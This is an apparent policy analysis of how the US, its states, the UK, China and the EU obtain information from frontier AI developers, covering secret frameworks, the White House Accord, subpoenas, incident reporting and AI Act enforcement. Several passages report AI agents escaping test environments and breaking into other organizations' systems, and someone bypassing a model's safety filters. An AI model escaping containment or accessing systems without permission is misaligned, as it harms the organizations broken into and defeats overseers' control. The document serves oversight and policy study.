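The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying Axios, reports that the framework covers advanced models with private weights and exempts those with open weights. If so, it leaves out the models for which the case for testing before release is strongest, because nobody can withdraw them afterward.

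The Blaze also reports that the company's employees face limits on using a new model during the 30-day review. Those limits would make the framework unusual among US federal measures, because they would affect internal deployment. But they would not apply to a model that a company never submitted, the loophole that the America First Policy Institute complained about.

Critics on both left and right argue that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both call it de facto licensing. The term seems fair for closed models with strong hacking abilities, since a developer that releases one without approval must now expect a letter. However, the evidence is still limited to two public cases, and the government coerced the company in only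 one of them. In the other, it made a request.

In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to publish the framework. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The Center for American Progress, whose article Conner also wrote, worries that a president could use secret criteria to favour one company or to give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

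National security is a good reason to hide the tests, because a developer or spy who knew them could prepare for them, but it is a weaker reason to hide everything else. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests copying export controls on encryption and computing hardware, for which the government published the thresholds, so that companies knew their obligations, but classified its assessment methods. A developer could then tell in advance whether it needed a review, and Congress could ask whether the government had followed its own rules.

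### The White House Accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor also checks it, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

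The government is not among the recipients, so officials would learn the results only if a company chose to share them. The Accord could help a company's directors understand its models better, and perhaps manage them better. It carries no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on December 3, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration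 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). There is no deadline for completing the audits, so a company could meet all the other deadlines before any auditing had been done.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Biden obtained similar voluntary pledges in 2023. The law firm also notes that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and that private plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A legal duty to share the same information with a regulator would carry less antitrust risk, because competitors would not have to meet.

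### Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission

The government could eventually obtain the audits another way, because a regulator can subpoena documents that a company already holds. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of that law, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

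The FTC did this without an AI law, using its long-standing authority to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company refuses to answer, the agency can ask a court to compel it. A subpoena can also obtain internal emails and drafts that no reporting form would cover. The FTC could use the same authority to help enforce the Accord, since a company that publicly promises an audit and never holds one may be deceiving its customers. It is uncertain whether the agency would bring such a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that negotiates the voluntary deadlines.

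The FTC's power is much better suited to investigating past harms than to anticipating future ones. The agency usually starts from a suspicion that a company has misled or harmed someone, so it has little to investigate when nobody outside the company has used a model. Documents may also take months to arrive, by which time the developer may have replaced the models they describe. It is too early to say how the FTC will use the information it obtains.

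### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its full requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 FLOP. These companies must publish a report with each new frontier model and an account of how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries, which the federal government does not require, give California regular but brief information about models that the public cannot use.

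Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Most kinds of incident count only if someone has died or been injured. This is probably why, as IFP noted, the law would not have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its models had hacked into other companies' systems. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would probably not have counted either.

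California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the deterrence model, a developer that stood to gain $200 million from skipping a required step would still gain far more than it lost, even if the state caught and punished it every time. The law therefore has to rely mostly on developers' concern for their reputations and their willingness to obey it.

New York's RAISE Act, which resembles California's law, takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) dates the governor's signing of the act to December 19, 2025, but Just Security dates it to March 2026, when the governor signed a set of amendments.

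Neither law lets regulators halt a release, and Kwon and Casper found that neither lets them independently check what developers report. Some states are starting to address the lack of independent checks. According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois now requires safety audits, and in October 2026 California's governor signed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors.

There is little enforcement to judge so far. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI denied it. The group could make the accusation because the framework was public. Incident reports, by contrast, are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services will not start publishing anonymized summaries of them until 2027.

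The federal government may also try to overturn these laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and to withhold some of a roughly $21 billion pool of federal broadband money from states that kept them. In January the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Trump's order named only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, but Mondaq lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among those it could affect. If those two laws were overturned, the states would lose their only regular source of information on internal models, though the federal government would lose little that it uses now.

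### The United Kingdom

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. It tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and attacks the safeguards around them, often before release. No law entitles it to do this, so a developer can refuse, limit or delay access without penalty.

The institute still learns things that most governments do not, as it did when it tested Fable 5's filters before launch. Developers have reason to cooperate because they get free expert testing and can tell customers about it. But the value of the testing depends on the developer agreeing with the findings. If the institute found a serious flaw and the company released the model anyway, British officials could complain in public, but they might then lose access to the next model.

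The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law. When the US government cut off foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026, the institute had already helped test the model, but the decisions to withdraw it and bring it back were made in America.

### China

China's system covers more companies than any of these and focuses mainly on what reaches the public. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 require companies whose services can influence public opinion to file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, added a security assessment for chatbots and similar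 services that can influence public opinion. In practice, companies must complete the filing for such services before launch. Services built on a model that another company has already filed can use a simpler registration with local authorities.

The filing includes information about development. Under technical requirements from 2024, companies must check samples of their training data and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must answer at least 90% of a sample of these questions acceptably. Officials can also ask a provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. But the test questions are mostly about content, including politics, discrimination and privacy, so they would detect criticism of the Communist Party much more reliably than an ability to help design a pathogen.

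The *Interim Measures* exempt organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore train a frontier model and use it internally for months without filing anything under these rules. The Chinese government may well know about such a model anyway, since it has close ties to large technology companies.

China's internet regulator acts on what it finds. By the end of 2024, it had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services. In June 2025, it reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against misuse. The campaign's targets included services that had skipped the filing process. Authorities can order a provider to suspend its service, which hurts a company that depends on that service far more than a small fine would.

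### Whether information led to action

The table compares the regimes by what the authority sees and how.

| Regime | What the authority sees | Way of seeing | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023–2025 | Projects, large clusters, developers' test results | Confidential reporting | From the planning of a training run | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison |
| June 2026 order | Capabilities, especially hacking | Hands-on testing by agreement | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None, but Commerce may use export controls |
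| White House Accord | Nothing by right, since reports go to the company's board | Private audit | No date for finished audits | None |
| FTC subpoenas | Incidents and safeguards | Compulsory documents and testimony | Usually after the event | Court enforcement |
| California's SB 53 | Developers' risk assessments, incidents | Public disclosure and confidential reporting | At release, every three months, and within 15 days of an incident | Up to $1 million per violation |
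| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | Within 72 hours of an incident | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | Capabilities and safeguards | Hands-on testing by agreement | Often before release | None |
| China's filing system | Training data and behaviour of public services | Confidential reporting, with a public list | Around launch | Suspension of the service, fines |

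Officials act on information most routinely in China, because they must decide whether to let a service operate and the filing is tied to that decision. Western testers have no such decision to make. When CAISI or the British institute finds a flaw, the developer acts, usually because it wants the flaw fixed.

Legislators in California and New York acted without this information from developers. They knew roughly from public sources what frontier models could do, and they passed laws to find out more, which is how the circular problem Kwon and Casper describe gets solved in practice. Under Biden's executive order, developers submitted reports and no visible action followed, though the order had little time to work.

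The June episode is the best evidence that new information can change what a government does while its political commitment stays about the same. On June 2 the administration promised not to require permission for new models. By June 12 it was requiring a licence for two of them, and the main thing it had learned in between was that someone had found a way around Fable 5's filters. The quarrel with Anthropic weakens the example, but the government's request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the quarrel doesn't fully explain the change.

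Later events in the same year suggest the opposite. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models had gone beyond their test environments. These incidents seem at least as serious as the earlier bypass, which had harmed nobody as far as Anthropic knew, but the administration responded with the Accord, a voluntary promise that models would not do this. The administration had the information in both cases. One difference is that it could use export controls, though with some strain, to keep a hacking tool from foreigners, while no similar federal power covered an American company's failure to contain its own model. The administration could have asked Congress for such a power, but the Accord says only that it may make sense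 to turn the commitments into law over time.

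## How the European Union obtains information from developers abroad

The European Union's AI Act, which has no federal equivalent in the United States, requires developers of the most capable models to report to the European Commission. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines. But most of the developers it needs information from are American, and the US government can forbid them to cooperate. In 2026 the Commission spent five months trying to get a European agency access to one American model. It also learned from the press about some incidents that it wanted developers to report.

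### What developers owe the Commission

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission can find out about models in development as well as released ones. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "systemic risk", its category for the most capable general-purpose models. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the Commission can also put a smaller model in this category after considering factors such as its number of parameters, the size of its dataset and its number of users.

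Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model has systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model among these large-scale harms.

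A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Commission has promised signatories more trust and warned other companies to expect more frequent and detailed requests for information. This gives companies a reason to sign, but it could also mean fewer questions for the companies with the most capable models.

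The Commission can get some information without going through the developer. The AI Office has an online tool that lets people who work with AI providers report violations securely, and another channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably use the online tool, though European law can probably do little to protect that engineer's job.

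### The dispute over the threshold

Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 is a poor guide to how many models the AI Office can act on now. Models on the European market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Most of the models on Epoch AI's list are so probably still in their grace period, and the newer models that the AI Office cares most about are too new to be on it. The list is also less reliable for image and video models, which have no standard tests from which to estimate compute. Epoch AI judged these one by one from users' preferences and their developers' computing resources.

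There is no public sign that the Commission has formally designated any model as having systemic risk. Individual designations are mostly unnecessary, because the presumption already gives models above the threshold the extra duties. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but none seems to have appeared. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has failed to notify the Commission or has notified it in confidence.

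Critics can argue that the threshold covers too many models, but raising it to 10^26 FLOP, the level in California's law, would reduce the number only briefly. Epoch AI dates the first model above that level, xAI's Grok 3, to February 2025, and projects around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Around 30 models had already passed the current threshold, a tenth as high, by mid-2025, so the increase would delay the growth by about a year and a half. It would also exempt both Mistral models on Epoch AI's list from the extra duties for systemic risk, which would then apply to no known European model.

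The opposite complaint is that the threshold misses models that perform well by using more computation per answer. The Commission can partly remedy this by designating smaller models, but only after it notices them.

The threshold determines which developers must come forward, but the Commission can send questions to any provider of a general-purpose model on the European market, whatever the model's size. The threshold therefore matters less than the dispute over it suggests. It matters a great deal, however, when a developer hides its most capable model, because the Commission cannot ask about a model it does not know exists.

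### From questions to fines

The AI Office prefers to start with conversation. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. The formal powers get progressively stronger:

| Article of the Act | What the Commission can do | When |
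|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and answers | Whenever it needs them to check compliance |
| 92 | Test a model itself | When the answers are insufficient, or the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | Impose a fine | After giving the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to reply |

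The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. It can issue a "qualified alert" by simple majority if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level. A third of its members can also ask the Commission to send a provider a request for information, though the AI Office may decline. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year from August 2025, when developers had duties but the AI Office had no power to enforce them. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 1, 2026, so no one could issue an alert for ten of those twelve months.

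Under Article 91 in the European Commission's text of the Act, a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the provider has to supply, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The provider has to answer. The main limitation is that officials must know roughly what to ask. They can demand the results of a test they have heard of, but a general question may not reveal a test they don't know about.

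Article 92 is meant for cases where written answers are not enough. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, contains the details. The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to turn off any logging that would record what the testers did, which should make the results more trustworthy because the developer could not prepare its next model for the same tests. No other government described so far has a legal right to such extensive access.

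The Commission can have outside experts do the testing. When it chooses them, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence but shrinks an already small pool of candidates.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs to find only that the provider appears to have broken the Act. American officials had no clear power of this kind when they moved against Anthropic's models in June 2026. The European power applies only to the European market, so it would not stop a company from using the model internally in California.

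### The price of refusing to answer

Article 101 in the European Commission's text sets a maximum fine of 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for all the offences it covers, including refusing to answer, giving misleading information and denying access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum for withholding information, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. That figure may come from a separate rule for providers of AI systems, who can be fined up to 1% or €7.5 million for misleading a national authority, according to Mondaq.

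The difference is large enough to change a company's calculation. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, 3% is €900 million, the fine in the earlier deterrence example, and 1% is €300 million. If hiding a safety problem were worth the same €200 million, the combined chance of detection and punishment would have to exceed 0.67 to deter the company under the 1% maximum, compared with 0.22 under the 3% maximum. Both fines are far above anything California can seek. The €15 million floor on the 3% maximum matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, which could include a well-funded laboratory with few customers.

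The Commission can easily tell when a developer refuses to answer, so the only uncertainty is whether it will impose the fine. Misleading answers are harder to detect without independent evidence, which is the best reason for the Commission to have the power to test models, even if it seldom uses that power.

A fine also takes time. The provider gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and can then ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review the fine. The court can cancel, reduce or increase it.

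### The staff of the AI Office

In 2026 a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the Union had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

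Some of the AI Office's officials thought this was too few staff. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* cites an April Politico report that they also felt the office lacked the authority within the Commission to handle a major crisis. The organization Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, fairly close to the 184 that IFP recommends for CAISI.

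Whether 40 people are enough depends on how many models they have to examine closely. If the projections for the end of 2028 are right, the safety unit at its present size would have roughly three to eight models above the threshold per staff member. The office could manage by concentrating on a few leading developers, but it also has other work. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 set of amendments to the Act, made it the supervisor of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, officials can inspect premises and interview people. According to Mondaq, these powers apply to systems rather than models, so they would seem to help more with a product like ChatGPT than with a model that OpenAI has not released.

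### Five months of talks about Claude Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the AI Office would not gain its enforcement powers for another four months. About 40 organizations got access to the model, most of them American companies such as Amazon, Apple and Google. According to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026), the only one outside the United States was the UK's AI Security Institute. The UK government, which had left the European Union and had no law on frontier AI, could therefore test the model, while the Commission could not.

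The Commission had some information about Mythos, even without access to the model. On May 6 Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told a committee of the European Parliament that her office's analysis showed "significant capabilities", and that other models would soon have them too. The analysis was enough to warn legislators that Europe's defences would come under pressure, but it could not show which European systems Mythos could break into. Hans de Vries, a former member of the management board of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took a calmer view at the same hearing. He pointed out that companies were already using weaker AI models successfully to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

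In May, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who was leading the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission and offered access to a new model with strong hacking abilities. The Commission welcomed the offer. Anthropic had not made a similar one, although the Commission had held four or five meetings with it by then, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, its spokesman Thomas Regnier avoided the question. He also could not say which European body would use OpenAI's model, or how that body would keep it secure.

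In late May, after a meeting in San Francisco, Anthropic made its own offer to give ENISA, rather than the AI Office, access to Mythos. The Commission confirmed the offer on June 1. The two sides still had to agree on terms, although Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reported the offer as already settled. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, describes discussions about how to guarantee secure access on the European side. According to Info.sk, they also had to settle what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return.

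Less than two weeks later, the US government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. On July 1, a day after Washington lifted the restrictions, the Commission said that the invitation had not yet led to any access and that it would "intensify" the talks (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). It was still unclear whether foreign institutions could use Mythos.

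Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September 10. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By then Mythos 5 was three months old, and Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it did not give to ENISA. According to Bloomberg's source, Anthropic did not give that version to the British institute either.

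The Commission credited "constructive engagement" for the access, and there is no public sign that it ordered Anthropic to provide the model under Article 92. The new powers may still have helped. Regnier had said in May that once they took effect, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it. Anthropic agreed the terms about five weeks after the powers took effect, though the end of the American restrictions explains the timing at least as well.

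### The first requests for information

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). On July 31, two days before the AI Office got its powers, the officials were already considering whether to follow up formally.

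*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received the Commission's first formal requests for information. Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, but that was probably when Virkkunen announced them on LinkedIn, since Borak's report had already appeared. The Commission did not name the companies.

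According to Mondaq, the EU sent two sets of requests. One asked developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. The other, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* does not separate the two and presents the requests as a response to the summer's incidents. That may be true of the first set, but the second concerned a much older dispute between AI companies and copyright holders, so the number 30 makes the exercise sound more concerned with safety than it was.

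The safety questions concerned developers' procedures. Officials asked how companies prevented people or other AI systems from stealing their models, and whether they ran their models in environments that the models could not escape. They also asked how much access companies gave to outside evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored use of a model after release (Nemko Digital; Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). These are sensible questions for a regulator that wants to compare developers, but a company could answer all of them accurately without revealing how often its models had escaped.

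In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on what developers told it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It had gained the right to run demanding tests of its own a month earlier but was evidently not yet ready to do so.

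On October 9 the scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control. Its members warned that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Virkkunen told the panel about incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had attracted the most attention.

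### Reports without an overall picture

On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a further set of questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Virkkunen explained the reason to journalists in Lisbon. She said the companies had answered the earlier requests and sent in incident reports as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

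Other accounts give an earlier date for the specific questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating the two companies over the incidents, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission approached the companies in October. Virkkunen may have meant only the latest round of questions. If her date is right, the Commission asked for a count of the incidents 14 weeks after its officials confirmed they knew about them.

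Virkkunen said that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, Anthropic found three break-ins by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. Before that review, even an honest report from Anthropic would have omitted all three.

A duty to report incidents works best for events that somebody is certain to notice, such as a plane crash. If an AI agent guesses a weak password and then leaves the system, both the company that owns the agent and the company whose password it guessed may fail to notice. To learn of such events, a regulator has to make developers search for them. The Commission's questions about monitoring move toward such a requirement, but its August questions concerned models already on the market, and these incidents happened in tests.

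The AI Office also needed to combine the reports. Each company can describe its own incidents, but only an authority that receives all the reports can tell whether incidents are becoming more common. For that it needs a shared definition of an incident and some idea of how many tests each company runs. A developer that checks 140,000 runs will find more incidents than one that checks 1,000, so without those figures a careful company could look dangerous because it checks more.

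### Whether the Act reaches a test environment

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to testing, and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

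The Commission agrees that it cannot police ordinary testing. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the European market, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform with customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why Europeans should care about an escape, but it doesn't establish that a law on products covers the testing itself.

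The Commission may have a better argument. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies already sell models in Europe, so they must assess systemic risks, including loss of control. An assessment that overlooked the possibility of agents breaking out could be inadequate even if the law did not cover the test itself. The notification rule also shows that legislators did not intend to ignore models completely until they were on sale. But Scannell's reading of the exemption is more natural if the models that escaped were still unreleased, which is probably one reason the AI Office is asking which models they were.

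This uncertainty has so far had little effect on what the Commission could find out. Both companies briefed it before the Act was enforceable, and according to Virkkunen, both answered the first requests. The exemption would matter more if a company refused to answer, arguing that the Act did not cover the test, or if the Commission tried to fine a company for what happened during the test.

The law mattered more in the case of Mythos, the most widely discussed model of the year, at least at first. From April until August 2 the Commission could only ask, because European legislators had deliberately given developers a year to comply before enforcement began. Even with its full powers, the Commission might not have been able to demand access to Mythos under the Act, since Anthropic had not put it on general sale. Sioli told Parliament that she hoped Anthropic would honour the Code of Practice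 if it released the model to the public.

However, Britain got access in April without any law, which suggests that the Commission lacked more than legal powers. It also lacked the British institute's record of more than two years of testing, though even that record did not get the institute access to Mythos 5.1.

### Whether more staff would have helped

The Commission probably lost some time because it was unprepared. In May it had not chosen a body to receive OpenAI's model, and in June it was still arranging secure access for ENISA. A unit with a secure laboratory and a record of testing might have been able to accept Anthropic's offer within days. But the American restrictions came less than two weeks after the Commission announced the offer, so faster officials might have gained a short period of testing and then lost access along with Anthropic's other foreign users.

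More staff might have helped more with the requests for information. Ten weeks passed between the first requests and the questions of November 6. A larger team could have read the answers sooner, and one with more experience of AI testing might have asked for a count of the incidents at the start. But that question was simple, so the number of staff can't be the whole explanation. The AI Office may have first wanted to settle what the Act allowed it to ask, or to hear from the scientific panel.

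The unfinished test environments are the strongest evidence of a capacity problem. Under Article 92, the Commission can now demand a model's weights, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal. If the Commission cannot store and run the weights securely, asking for them would be irresponsible, and developers would have a good reason to object.

### Leverage over American companies

On paper, the Commission has strong leverage over any developer that wants to sell in Europe. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the regulator can reach companies based in the US and can fine them just for refusing an information request. Christoph estimates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

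This kind of leverage works badly for a model like Mythos. A regulator's final threat is to keep a product off the market, but the Commission's complaint was that Europeans could not get Mythos. Keeping it out would have left European hospitals and power companies no better protected against attackers with similar tools. Anthropic could also point out that it was limiting access for safety reasons, which is what regulators usually ask for.

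The American government can weaken the Commission's position further. During the June restrictions, Anthropic could not have given ENISA access to its newest model without a licence, so a European fine would have penalized the company for obeying American law. President Trump also threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. The Commission may therefore hesitate to impose a large fine on an AI company, even if it has enough evidence.

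These limits apply less to written answers about, for example, how many agents escaped than to model access. Such answers reveal much less, and there is no sign that the US government has tried to stop companies from giving them. So while weak leverage is a good explanation for the delay over Mythos, it is a poor explanation for why the Commission's information about the incidents is incomplete.

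### Willingness to use the powers

The Commission sent its first requests less than four weeks after its powers began, which is quick for a new regulator. The Digital Omnibus delayed the Act's rules on high-risk systems but not these powers. The fine against Google shows that the Commission will sometimes accept a dispute with Washington. In Dublin in October, Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to "take all necessary steps" against companies that broke the Act.

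It has been more cautious about going beyond questions. By early December it had not publicly ordered an evaluation, required a company to reduce a risk or imposed a fine under its new powers over general-purpose models. Christoph, writing before those powers took effect, worried that companies would treat the Code of Practice as a gesture if the AI Office kept relying on informal talks. He saw a more encouraging precedent in the Digital Services Act. The Commission began enforcing that law against large online platforms in 2023 and opened proceedings within months. Those cases produced no fines in the first year, but platforms that had treated the rules as a formality began to take them more seriously.

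On that comparison, four months without a penalty is weak evidence of a lack of will. The Commission's conduct in the Mythos talks is harder to excuse. It could have publicly asked for access in April, even without the power to insist, and Anthropic would have lost some goodwill by refusing just before the AI Office became its regulator. Regnier's answer was evasive, so the Commission may not have formally asked even by May.

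The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's sources. Publicly, a spokesperson has confirmed only that the Commission is assessing the companies' replies. If it opens proceedings, it will have to decide whether to use its right to test their models, and the companies will have a reason to contest its reading of the research exemption. If a court ruled for the companies, the Commission could still ask about models on sale, but it would rely on developers to volunteer what happens in their tests.

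## How other regions could pool what they know

OpenAI and Anthropic take the European Commission's questions seriously because both want to keep selling to about 450 million Europeans. Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America have no frontier developer, and none has an office that can fine an AI company for the whole region. Their governments still know things that would be useful to their neighbours. One may have tested a chatbot in its own language, another may have investigated an AI-assisted fraud, and a third may have approved a huge data centre. Two groups of countries already share far more sensitive information about their nuclear material.

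### What members could pool

| What members could pool | What they might learn | What it requires of them |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | How models behave, especially in local languages | Common test methods, and permission to pass on confidential results |
| Incident reports | Whether the same failure or attack is occurring in several countries | A shared definition of an incident, and some way of collecting reports at home |
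| Data centre and chip records | How much computing capacity the region has and who owns it | National laws that make operators report |
| Expert staff | How to interpret everything else | Lending scarce people, and letting foreigners work on sensitive questions |
| Bargaining power over market access | Whatever developers will disclose in order to keep selling | Willingness to lose a product if the talks fail |

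Test results are probably the easiest information to pool first, because anyone can buy access to most released models. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise in which government bodies, including Kenya's and Singapore's, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Developers have less commercial reason to test in Khmer or Hausa than in English, so a region that tests in its own languages could find failures the developer doesn't know about.

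Southeast Asia could share reports of AI incidents through a system it already has. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) runs a regional team that exchanges information on cyberattacks, and all ASEAN members have joined the team's platform, according to Crowell & Moring's *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026*. Adding a category for attacks that involved AI would be much simpler than creating a new body.

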